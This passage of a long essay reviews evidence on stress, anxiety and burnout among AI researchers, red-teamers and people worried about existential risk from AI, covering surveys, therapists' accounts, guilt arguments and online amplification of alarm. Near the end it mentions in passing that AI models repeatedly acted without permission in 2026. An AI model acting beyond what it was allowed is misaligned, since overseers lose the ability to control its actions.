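Other findings are mixed. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, and found a psychological toll and little support from employers. More than half had less than a year's experience, so the study could not have detected much long-term harm. Anthropic, by contrast, surveyed its own red-teamers about their wellbeing and found that they felt positive about the work. The results could differ because of the material, the working conditions or what people are willing to tell the company that pays them. In February 2026, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* still described research on red-teamers' mental health as limited.

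Researchers have studied content moderators more rigorously than red teamers. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) examined two groups of moderators, one working for contractors in several countries and the other in the United States. It compared the US group with people in technical support and data labelling. The researchers used clinical diagnostic interviews, which none of the red-team studies did. They found signs of harm in both groups of moderators and suggested that the results might also apply to red teaming. But they had not assessed anyone before the job began, so they could not rule out that the moderators were already more vulnerable.

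Confidentiality probably hides some of the problem. Many red-teamers sign agreements not to discuss what they find, and many are contractors who could lose their next assignment by complaining. But someone who tests whether a model can break into a computer network may never see a violent image. Disturbing material therefore probably explains little of the stress among AISI's cyber testers, who have more reason to be troubled when a model succeeds in breaking in.

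### Loss of purpose

Some staff at frontier labs are troubled more by what AI has already done to their jobs than by what it might do to humanity. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures come from Anthropic's June report *When AI Builds Itself*, as summarised by Huxiu.

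The report quotes an employee who feels, on days when everything works, that nothing they do matters because AI does it all faster and better than they ever could. When everything breaks, the same employee can't tell why and realises they no longer know what they are doing. Another employee had not written any code by hand for about five months.

Engineers have also become lonelier. Fiona Fung, who leads the engineering teams for two of Anthropic's Claude products, said on a podcast that staff who spent their days working with AI agents were talking to each other less. Her team responded with pair-programming lunches, hackathons and scheduled time for making things together. Survey researchers could easily mistake this loneliness for an effect of working on AI risk, even though it has little to do with risk.

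Not everyone minds the change. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, which describes a study of the company's own staff, quotes an engineer who used to believe they enjoyed writing code and now thinks they only enjoy what they get out of it. Others missed parts of writing code themselves, and some worried that they were losing deeper skills, including those they needed to check Claude's work. The company chose which quotations to publish, so the quotations cannot show which reaction is more common. But Anthropic has little obvious reason to exaggerate its employees' unhappiness, which makes the negative comments more credible.

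At Meta, staff complained about being made to work on AI. In March 2026 the company moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into a new AI division, where many of them labelled data and rated models' answers. Experienced engineers were doing repetitive work to train systems that might replace people like them. An internal memo said the transfers were not optional, and staff began to call themselves "draftees". TechSpot reported that a former employee had told the BBC that people who refused had to quit. Meta has reportedly softened its approach since.

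In June, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that morale was at or near its worst in his 20 years at the company. Meta had laid off about 8,000 people in May, which would have damaged morale regardless of what the remaining employees worked on.

### Felix Hill's account

The most detailed first-hand account of stress in AI research hardly mentions catastrophe. In his October 2024 essay *200Bn Weights of Responsibility* (Hill, 2024), Felix Hill, who worked at Google DeepMind, described the pressures on researchers after ChatGPT made their field famous. He wrote that he had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in 2023 with acute psychosis, and that stress was probably an important factor. Severe anxiety and depression followed. His mother died that April after a long illness, and he described the period as turbulent for him personally as well as for AI.

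He said one cause of his stress was that he could no longer get away from his work. At a friend's 40th birthday party, guests he barely knew queued to ask him about AI, the one subject he was trying not to think about. He had stopped watching the news because it might make him anxious, but advertisements during football matches mentioned AI too.

Competition between companies was another source of stress. Hill compared AI research to taking part in a war, though he acknowledged that the comparison was tenuous. Small improvements in a language model could change a company's market value by billions of dollars, and nothing in researchers' training had prepared them for that. Many had not entered the field for money, and he thought sudden wealth could cause anxiety, especially when the changes that brought it also made people enjoy their jobs less.

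Several of the causes of stress Hill described concerned the loss of the scientific career he had known. Progress seemed to come mainly from making models larger, which left little for a scientist with an original idea to do. Testing such an idea properly could mean training the largest models repeatedly, which even the richest companies couldn't afford. If an idea did work, the employer might want to keep it secret, so researchers often didn't know whether they could publish. Starting a company was a way to avoid these frustrations, but Hill knew from experience that founders could be lonely.

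He added, based on conversations with friends, that people with social anxiety struggled in the very large teams that modern AI requires. Frequent departures made this worse by breaking up supportive groups and turning trusted colleagues into rivals.

Hill did not list fear of human extinction among the causes. His essay is one person's account and predates the most alarming developments of 2026, so it does not show that such fear is harmless. But he and Shali both described under their own names how work had affected their health, and both blamed things that could happen in any industry growing this fast. People whose distress comes from fear of catastrophe may be less willing to be identified, particularly if they still work on the models that frighten them.

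## How belief in a coming catastrophe turns into chronic strain

Rodriguez consulted a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. In her interview with Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, she said their clients tend to start out excited, then feel a constant low-level sense of emergency, and after some years in the field fall into a cycle of overwork and collapse. Her account is second-hand and covers only people who sought help. No study seems to have followed anyone through the whole sequence, so there is better evidence for the individual stages than for their order.

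### From excitement to exhaustion

Rodriguez felt a high when she first believed that existential risks were real. She thought she had learned something important and true that few others took seriously. It felt strange to enjoy such a discovery, but the therapists told her the reaction was common in their clinical experience. Greenberg plausibly conjectures that special knowledge about the fate of the world attracts people whatever the subject, and that a mission also gives them a purpose and a community.

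Therapists also observe this sense of emergency. Hannah Boettcher, a therapist with many clients who take existential risk very seriously, explains the biology in 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*. When people sense a threat, their bodies prepare to fight, run or freeze before they have had time to reason. This response suits an encounter with a predator, which is over within minutes. The threat doesn't end that quickly for someone who expects a catastrophe at an unknown date, which may be why the reaction persists. This explanation is conjecture, as none of the therapists reported measuring clients' heart rates or stress hormones.

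Boettcher also said that existential risk was not often the main reason people came to therapy, "at least not yet or not with me". She thought people naturally tended to put such fears out of mind. The interview predates the alarming developments of 2026, so the proportion of people who seek therapy mainly for this reason may have risen.

The therapists saw hypervigilance in their clients, including compulsive checking of news sites and X. Rodriguez suspected that watching a danger approach feels safer than risking a surprise. To explain why checking doesn't calm people, Greenberg described a friend who is terrified of flying but flies often, constantly checking the weather and canceling if it looks doubtful. Facing a fear normally weakens it, but this friend learns only that flying is safe in perfect weather and after constant checking. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, people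 who check a stressful news story learn of no new danger and only remind themselves of the old one.

Rodriguez pointed out that the comparison with flying is flawed, because flying is safe and AI may not be. She still thought it applied to the checking, because reading every update makes nobody safer. Compulsive checking among clients is a clinical observation, but the idea that checking maintains the fear comes from the treatment of phobias, and applying it to AI is conjecture.

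Difficulty switching off was the most common problem in Greenberg's survey, but fear, ambition or a demanding manager could each cause it. Rodriguez had thought she worked hard purely to do good, but on reflection she realized she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her.

Greenberg thinks fear makes people work as hard as they can until they burn out. When they recover, the danger is still there and they have lost time, which could easily start the cycle again. The therapists saw this cycle of overwork and collapse mainly in people who had been in the field longer, and one of Greenberg's respondents described it similarly, so it is a clinical observation with some anecdotal support.

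First-hand accounts suggest that the stages can overlap. In a much-discussed LessWrong essay from late 2022, the writer recalled a period in 2015 and 2016 when even the way a workshop dealt with its rubbish seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. Life felt "epic" and often thrilling, but there were also spells of despair, and the period ended in a brush with severe depression. *Sam's shortform*, a series of online notes, describes anxiety about extinction that built up over about a year from March 2023. Its writer is no longer anxious about the end of the world, but still feels anxious when acting and depressed when not.

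Other people hold the belief without the strain. Some readers of the 2022 essay replied that they expected AI to wipe out humanity but felt nothing like the state it described. Another forum user had put the chance of doom above 50% for a few years with no apparent harm to their mental health. So the belief alone is not enough to cause the strain, and sometimes the anxiety may come first. One reader knew two people who seemed to blame environmental collapse for an anxiety that had other causes.

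### Six patterns from one therapist's practice

Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, described six patterns in a 2023 online post. He illustrated each with an example altered to hide the client's identity.

- Alex, an engineer at a startup that fights ageing, thinks advanced AI will either destroy humanity or cure ageing without his help. He quits his job and wonders whether to bother investing, exercising or flossing his teeth.
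- Bella, who is an anxious person anyway, can't tell whether the danger is one year away or five, and feels she can do nothing about it.
- Chang, who works at an AI lab, has made AI safety part of his identity. He constantly checks what its best-known figures are posting, has nobody nearby to discuss it with, and feels that his family don't understand.
- Dmitry, a student, neglects everything except AI safety. He burns out without realising what has happened, then becomes depressed because he can't work.
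- Ezra, a recent graduate, feels less talented than everyone else in the field. He applies to several organisations without success and takes a job elsewhere.
- Francesca, an academic, finds the arguments for existential risk convincing but doubts herself because many leading scientists don't.

Ivanov based these patterns on his own clients, but did not say how many he had or how often each pattern occurred. He offered his services as a therapist at the end of the post, which gave him a reason to present the problems as distinctive. One reader had all six despite having nothing to do with AI safety. Ivanov agreed that the problems were not unique to the field, but said they were far more common among his AI safety clients than among his other clients.

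Bella, Chang and Dmitry fit the sequence that Rodriguez's therapists described. Ezra's trouble has more to do with a competitive job market, and Francesca's comes from not knowing whether there is an emergency. Fear of catastrophe therefore explains only some of what Ivanov saw.

### The guilt argument

An expected-value calculation can seem to justify Dmitry's neglect of everything except work. Suppose that a career in AI safety cuts the chance of human extinction by one in 100 million. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 lives in expectation. Someone who works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years works 80,000 hours, so each hour saves 0.001 of a life in expectation.

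A three-hour evening off would mean 0.003 fewer lives saved in expectation, so 333 such evenings would mean about one fewer life saved. Counting future generations would make the loss far larger. The one-in-100-million figure is only an illustration, but a person who believes something like it may find it hard to enjoy a film.

Boettcher has struggled with the same idea, which she puts as a rule that any unused capacity is "a moral error". In interview excerpts that 80,000 Hours published separately, she calls the position "quite defensible" but says that following it keeps people almost out of energy, because they spend it as soon as they recover it. *Escaping the anxiety trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people who try to do as much as possible never finish, and that however much they do in a day, just as much seems to remain.

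Guilt also persists because it often works, at least for a while. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that high achievers learn that being harsh on themselves improves their performance, and then become afraid to stop. *Impact obsession* (2023), another essay on the forum, contrasts people who strive because they would otherwise feel worthless with people who already feel good enough and take their limits into account. The two groups might look the same at work for months.

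The argument's main error is valuing an extra hour of work at the average for the whole career. Suppose a researcher produces one unit of work an hour in a 40-hour week, and that working 60 hours cuts her hourly output by 40%. Her weekly output falls from 40 units to 60 × 0.6, or 36, so she gives up 20 hours of free time and does less to prevent extinction. A 60-hour week produces less than a 40-hour week whenever hourly output falls by more than a third.

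The 40% is also only an illustration. The economist John Pencavel analysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War and found that they produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. Research is very different work, and some people may tolerate long weeks better. If hourly output fell by only 20%, the researcher would produce 48 units, and each extra hour would be worth 0.4 of a normal one. The guilt argument would then still apply, but it would be weaker.

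Greenberg and his co-author put the same idea into an equation in their self-help book:

value produced = time × efficiency × importance

Time is the number of hours worked, efficiency is output per hour, and importance is how much the work matters by the person's own values. Greenberg said the most obvious way to raise the total is to work more hours, which works as long as the other two factors stay the same. But he thinks it is the worst way for many people who are already productive, and he has to keep reminding himself of this.

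Longer hours usually change efficiency. Suppose a researcher's hourly output falls steadily from 1 unit in a 40-hour week to 0.6 units in a 60-hour week.

| Hours per week | Output per hour | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 36 |

She produces the most at 45 hours. The importance of her work multiplies every figure in the last column by the same amount, so 45 hours is best whether the stakes are high or low. Higher stakes strengthen the case for working 45 hours instead of 40, but they give her no reason to work 60.

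A weekly calculation also leaves out burnout. Someone who worked 60 hours a week at full efficiency for 30 weeks and then could not work for 20 would produce 1,800 units in a year, while a colleague who worked 40 hours a week throughout would produce 2,000.

A comment on Boettcher's excerpts reproduces a survey response from someone who left a job working with children after effective altruists convinced them they were needed elsewhere. They became unhappy, their output fell for years, and they later found they could no longer do the old job as well. They wished they could pay about a third of their net worth to undo the damage.

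The argument also depends on the work doing good. *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) starts from the possibility that the work does harm. If a career had a 60% chance of cutting the risk by one in 100 million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit would be 16 lives instead of 80. People in that position need to think carefully about which they are doing, but the essay argues that pushing themselves hard leaves them less time to reflect and makes them more prone to motivated reasoning.

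Even someone who accepts all this may feel guilty. A researcher who sees her friends only because it keeps her productive has to justify every dinner with them. Greenberg says he has friends because he values human connection, not because they make him more effective. He thinks people who have to justify everything by the good it does end up deceiving themselves.

### How much fear is proportionate

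Rodriguez suggested that such exceptionally big problems probably deserve more worry than people give them. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse's "smoke detector principle" offers some support. If a false alarm does harm c and a missed fire does harm C, a detector should go off whenever the chance of a fire is above roughly c ÷ C. When a missed fire is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1%, so most of a good detector's alarms will be false. Extinction would be so great a loss that even a small chance of it seems to justify alarm.

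This reasoning works for a short alarm that gets people out of a building, but anxiety that lasts ten years does much more harm and may achieve nothing. Boettcher told 80,000 Hours that dread can help people see what they value and move them to act, but that beyond some level it is only painful.

Greenberg asked Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controlled how much fear she felt, a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns. She had been inclined to think that constant fear was the correct response, but she immediately said she would turn the dial down a long way, though not to zero. The exercise separates how bad a danger is from how much fear helps in dealing with it. Greenberg also pointed out that even grief comes in waves, and people who felt it at full strength all the time could not function.

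Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which works out at slightly over 1% a year. A British man in his early sixties has about the same chance of dying in the next twelve months, and most such men don't live in constant terror. Extinction would also kill their children and everyone else, so it deserves far more effort to prevent, but a person's fear can't grow in proportion to the number of deaths.

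In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, asks which parts of normal life people should suspend because of AI risk. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but not someone who has a year. Sacrifices also make more sense when people know what will work, and she thought people mostly did not know how to make AI safe. She wrote that it would not surprise her if the most dangerous period came in a couple of years or in more than thirty.

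Many people at frontier labs now have short timelines, which makes the emergency look more urgent. Salamon's advice on sleep still mostly holds, because even two years is far too long to go without enough of it. She also said her conclusion depended more on how little people knew about making AI safe than on how soon the danger might come.

The 2022 LessWrong essay went further, arguing that someone whose body is in emergency mode is not seeing reality accurately unless their survival depends on what they do in the next few minutes. One reader replied with the example of a person locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit combination lock, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take about 28 hours, so the prisoner has good reason to start at once. Another reader answered that panic would not help and the prisoner would do better to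 work through the combinations calmly.

### When weighing the evidence misfires

In cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety, clients often weigh the evidence for and against a frightening thought. Greenberg's example is someone who gets no reply to a text and fears that a friend no longer likes them. People often feel better after this exercise because it makes their thinking more realistic.

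Asking clients to re-examine the evidence for a fear can fail with someone who has spent years studying AI risk, because that person has already weighed the evidence and may reach the same conclusion again. The exercise can also seem dismissive if the therapist knows less about AI. In Ivanov's example, Bella's therapist treated her fear as irrational, which made her more anxious and left her feeling that even her therapist did not understand her. Boettcher instead has clients step back from a thought without disputing it, so the therapy does not depend on who is right about AI.

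Evidence can still help people who are certain of disaster. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that such people are overconfident, and that even a modest chance of success gives them something to work for. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 99% might therefore benefit more from weighing the evidence than someone who puts it at 15%.

### Whether fear distorts the odds

A therapist who never questions the estimate of risk may miss the possibility that fear produced it. Psychologists have repeatedly found that anxious people tend to overestimate the chance of bad events. The 2022 essay argued that constantly thinking about AI can be a way to avoid an older pain, and that people in this state reason in ways that keep the fear going. Its writer accepted that the arguments for AI risk might still be correct.

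Many readers thought the essay wrongly treated everyone who was afraid of AI as deluded. In another online discussion, *Suppose that what's going on is, lots of very smart people have preverbal trauma*, participants doubted that childhood trauma could distort researchers' judgement about extinction without also distorting it on questions where they can check the answer. One participant suggested a milder explanation, that ideas about doom or salvation spread easily, so people who believe them may overestimate their probability and take serious actions that turn out to be mistakes.

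The milder explanation is more convincing, but it does not show that any particular estimate is too high. Fear can also lead to denial, and employees who own shares in AI companies have a financial reason to think the danger is small. Fear can hardly explain the 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer. It could more easily explain part of the gap between that figure and estimates above 50%. Researchers could test this by asking anxious and calm people with similar knowledge to forecast the next year of AI progress, then comparing their accuracy. However, good one-year forecasts would not prove that someone was right about extinction.

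## Whether online discussion amplifies the alarm

Critics who say that online discussion "amplifies" fear of AI mean that it adds fear the evidence doesn't justify. Showing that people worry more after reading about AI risk isn't enough to prove this, because someone who reads good evidence of a danger ought to worry more. *The social amplification of risk framework*, a review of research on how people react to hazards, points out that discussion can also leave people less concerned.

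Online discussion could amplify alarm by changing what people believe or how they feel. A researcher might raise her P(doom) because everyone around her has a high one. Or she might keep the same estimate but become more distressed because she reads about the risk every evening.

Repetition distorts beliefs when people mistake it for independent evidence. Suppose a researcher starts with a P(doom) of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks an expert is twice as likely to sound alarmed if the danger is real. If five experts each reach an alarming view separately, she should double the odds five times, to 32 to 19, or about 63%. If all five took their view from the same podcast, she should double the odds only once, to 2 to 19, or just under 10%. If she didn't notice that they shared a source, she would overestimate the risk by about 53 percentage points. These numbers are only illustrative, but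 people in a small field who read the same few writers could easily make this mistake.

### Ranking and repeated exposure

Sites that rank posts by the response they draw may favour alarming ones. The best experimental evidence on negative language comes from Upworthy, a news site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story between 2013 and 2015. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering about 205 million headline views. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views.

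Sad words increased clicks, but words associated with fear slightly reduced them, which surprised the researchers. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and affects their reputation. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) supports this for negative news in general, but not for fear in particular.

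Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with posts about AI risk. But a 2023 LessWrong compilation of mental health resources for people worried about AI scored 271 points, which suggests that a post needn't be alarming to reach the front page. Its popularity may also reflect how many readers were frightened.

The ranking of posts matters more if people keep reading alarming ones. Doomscrolling, the compulsive reading of alarming news or posts, may do more harm than reading a single post, but anxious people may also be more inclined to doomscroll. A 2026 review, *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults*, calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over time to find out whether the doomscrolling or the anxiety comes first. It also warns against equating doomscrolling with problematic social media use in general.

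Moods may also spread between users. In 2012 Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 people for a week. Those who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was only about one word in a thousand. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) observed Twitter users without changing their feeds. Before posting something negative, people had on average seen about 4% more negative content than the baseline. This could be contagion, or the users and the people they followed could have been reacting to the same news.

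*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain to get around that problem, because rain can affect people in one city but not their friends in another. It found that rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of posts by their friends in places where it wasn't raining. For each person affected directly, the rain altered the posts of about one to two others. This is good evidence that emotional expression spreads, but posts are a poor guide to how people feel. None of these studies covered AI researchers.

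Stress may make people harder to alarm. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to read articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and then tell someone else about it. The articles concerned participants less if the researchers had put them under stress beforehand. But a short stressful task in a laboratory is very different from years of strain.

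### A newcomer's search for reassurance

In 2023 a content writer described on the Effective Altruism Forum how she became frightened of AI. At first she worried that a chatbot would take her job. Then she came across interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and began to worry that AI would kill her. She looked for someone less bleak and found a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which one of the hosts had warned listeners to skip if they weren't ready for an existential crisis.

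She spent about a month looking for an article that said most experts expected nothing so drastic. The AI Impacts survey reassured her somewhat, but she soon spent every free moment looking up the timelines and P(doom) of anyone who sounded credible. She compared it to getting diagnoses from about 30 doctors. She couldn't tell whether the most pessimistic people were simply the loudest.

She said she was prone to existential anxiety, and she is not an AI researcher. Her story still shows how someone can end up with a distorted sample of opinions without an algorithm causing it. She was searching for opinions about doom, and most people who publish such opinions think about doom a lot. But some of her alarm was a response to information. Hinton had helped invent the technology, so his warning was a good reason to take the danger more seriously.

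### Experiments with alarming headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct experiments on AI. The three online experiments, run in 2024, had 10,800 participants in total from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

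The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. People remained more concerned about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses, and reading about extinction did not consistently reduce that concern.

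A few headlines can therefore slightly change the public's beliefs about AI. Whether this counts as amplification is unclear, because the experiments had no standard for how worried people ought to be. A participant who had never heard that leading scientists fear extinction learned something true from a headline that mentioned it. Hoes and Gilardi also measured people's ratings of risk rather than their mood. The second experiment asked about feelings toward AI, but the article gives no result for that question.

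AI researchers might react less than the public, since many already have a settled view. The experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also read a text about AI risk, and some were unimpressed. One thought its forecasts seemed to rely on the same kind of reasoning as Ray Kurzweil's books, which extrapolate from growth in computing power to human-level AI. But a researcher may read alarming posts every day for years, and no experiment has tested the effect of that.

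### Deference, status and silence

Few people can check forecasts about AI for themselves, so most rely on someone else's judgement. Trusting people inside the labs is often reasonable because they see models that nobody else can, but this exclusive access also makes their mistakes hard to detect.

Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* examines small groups on the fringes of the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong. Brennan, a member of the community, interviewed ten people connected with these groups, several of which had become abusive or chaotic. People who had learned to distrust ordinary experts could end up deferring to a charismatic person instead. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists do outsource their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities".

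Rationalists also admire people who take ideas seriously, which means working out what follows from a belief and acting on it. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and changes careers looks more serious than someone who gives the same odds and carries on. That admiration could reward people for sounding alarmed, but also for being honest about what they think. Nobody seems to have measured whether more pessimistic researchers gain status.

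People who aren't worried have less reason to post about AI risk. Few researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry, yet the newcomer had trouble finding unworried experts online. Some may stay quiet because they have been told that speaking is dangerous. Taylor, who doubted that human-level AI was close, has written that people discouraged her from publishing her estimate of when it would arrive, arguing that open discussion would bring it sooner.

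Online discussion can also understate alarm, because lab employees and government testers may have frightening information that they can't share. Researchers could test whether it overstates or understates alarm overall by comparing the P(doom) of people who post often with that of randomly chosen colleagues in the same jobs.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit he co-founded, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He argued that humanity was very likely doomed because making AI safe was extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. Since people might lose the will to continue, he suggested they aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

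Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, log₂(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the chance that humanity survives. Each extra unit doubles the odds. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who thinks survival is almost impossible can therefore still feel that they have achieved something. Using log odds doesn't change which of two plans is better, because the plan with the higher chance of survival also has the higher log odds.

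The post's date left some readers unsure whether Yudkowsky meant it. A later comment, which he had approved, said only the title and one answer at the end were jokes. One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears. They guessed that such ideas badly hurt 10–40% of AI researchers, but admitted knowing little about researchers' mental states. Another complained that MIRI had not dealt properly with the effect of Yudkowsky's recent writing on the communities that supported it.

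In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, objected to the phrase "die with dignity". He found it depressing and noted that it usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", a card-game term for looking for the few draws that could still win a losing game. He told commenters that a leading alignment researcher had just said Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but did not know how large it was.

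Ladish did not dispute Yudkowsky's odds and thought they were both recommending the same strategy. If he was right, the post's framing added to some people's discouragement without changing their beliefs about the danger. But the evidence is one tearful reader and one unnamed researcher, and Ladish accepted that others might find the original wording helpful. Some readers also worried that, under his alternative, people who thought they had found the only way to win might do something reckless, whereas dignity suggests caution.

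### Breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR

The most serious accounts of harm concern MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. They are mostly about workplaces and friendships, and online writing has a smaller role. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, described a psychotic break in October 2017 in which she believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was then severely depressed for months. She wrote that at least three other people in the same social circle had been in psychiatric hospitals, though most people in it had no such breakdown.

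Taylor thought the atmosphere had contributed. In early 2017 a prominent researcher was convincing people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and the leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner. MIRI became secretive, and researchers heard that they shouldn't ask one another what they were working on. When Taylor disagreed about timelines, someone in the community told her she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality". She had spent over a year among people who encouraged her to consider that a blog post could help destroy the world, so she did not find it surprising that she came to believe her own thoughts could do the same.

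In the comments, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, offered another explanation. He thought most of the people who became psychotic had been involved with a group around a former head of MIRI. He said the group encouraged psychedelic drug use and paranoia about MIRI and CFAR. He acknowledged that he did not have hard evidence for every point.

Taylor disputed this in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She had taken psychedelics before she talked much with the man, and she said that at least two former MIRI employees who had little contact with him had also experienced psychosis. Most of the ideas that fed her delusions were online, widely known or part of her job, which involved thinking about scenarios where AI tortures enormous numbers of people. Two others who had been psychotic also denied that he was the main cause of their psychosis.

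A former colleague who overlapped with Taylor at MIRI agreed that its leaders had adopted shorter timelines and tried to persuade others of them. The colleague also agreed that major mental health problems were unusually common in and around the two organisations, but thought the leaders sincerely believed what they said and had not meant to harm anyone. The colleague did not remember any ban on knowing roughly what others were doing.

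Readers mostly sided with Alexander. By the time Taylor replied, her original post had fallen from more than 200 points to 61, while his comment had 382. Readers may have found his evidence better or preferred an explanation that blamed something outside the two organisations, since votes can favour comforting stories as well as frightening ones.

These accounts cannot settle the dispute. Taylor had lost days of sleep and taken psychedelics, and either can contribute to psychosis. Nobody in the discussion knew how often psychosis occurs in comparable groups, and the surveys of PhD students that some readers cited measured depression and anxiety instead. Recruitment may also matter, since Brennan found that most members of the dysfunctional groups were already mentally ill, traumatised, unemployed or otherwise in a precarious position. Taylor's account is more convincing as a description of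 how secrecy and deference made a frightening idea hard to question.

### Accusations of a cult, and a date to reconsider

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and François Chollet, then at Google, thought the damage went well beyond a few organisations. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun called the people spreading these warnings "apocalyptic cults" and wrote that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". Chollet sometimes heard from people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped making long-term plans. He had also come across people who believed AI would soon make everyone so rich that nobody needed to save, and he considered both groups cults.

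The two men were responding to messages from an online chat group run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Members of the group described months of grief and trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. A critic of the movement had selected the messages, so they don't show how common such distress was. The messages fit poorly with LeCun's claim that pessimists give up, since people who have given up don't usually join a campaign. LeCun also objected that a small number of radicals with wealthy donors had too much influence on regulators.

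*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, makes a more sympathetic case. Its writer joined the rationalist community in 2011 and thought AI posed a real danger. But the post argues that the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, with each new warning seeming more urgent than the last. A friend of the writer compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but only loops. The post suggests that some of the desperation comes from old psychological pain, and that years of fear exhaust people without bringing a solution any closer. The writer also thinks the Center for Applied Rationality helped inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI, so the campaign may have backfired.

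The writer proposed that the community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if, by January 2028, the situation felt much as it did in 2025. The first commenter to reply objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 would prove little.

A calculation supports the objection. Suppose alarmed people give a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2028 and calm people give none. If no catastrophe happens by then, someone who started out thinking each side equally likely to be right should raise the calm side's chance only from 50% to about 51%. The post's test is slightly better than this because it covers the general feel of the situation as well as survival. Even so, after AI models repeatedly acted without permission in 2026, few researchers would say things feel as they did in mid-2025.

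Another reader suggested testing whether people feel worse once they accept that AI is an existential risk, and better if they later change their minds. Researchers could measure this with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a standard questionnaire in which people rate ten words for pleasant emotions and ten for unpleasant ones from 1 to 5. The reader also suggested using heart-rate data from smartwatches, and testing whether people who take up exercise or meditation become less likely to believe in the risk. The post's writer welcomed the idea but felt poorly suited to carrying it out, and nobody appears to have done so since.

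### When alarm follows events, and when talk helps

Discussion may have become more alarming because AI itself has become more alarming. Lab employees grew more outspoken in 2026 as models became more capable and harder to control, and they were reacting partly to what they had seen at work. One reader of the 2025 post made a similar point, citing the statement on extinction that leading researchers signed in 2023 as evidence that the argument had persuaded many experts, while cranks usually persuade people who know little about a subject.

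Timing alone can't show that events cause the alarm, because every incident also produces a wave of posts. Fear can also be exaggerated when the danger is real. As another participant noted, people can be terrified or calm whether or not doom is coming.

Talking to others who share the worry can also be a relief. The newcomer posted on the forum partly because her friends and family thought her fears were ridiculous. Mike Blume, whom Brennan interviewed, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist group house. Believing that the future depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program helped him do both, though he thought nobody could live like that forever. The people around him helped him learn useful skills and build a more stable life.

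Brennan found that groups did better when they had something practical to do, such as programming or writing papers for the public. Groups that went wrong tended to spend hours analysing their members' motives and feelings. Ten interviews can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that the topic of discussion may matter more than the amount.

### How to separate amplification from information

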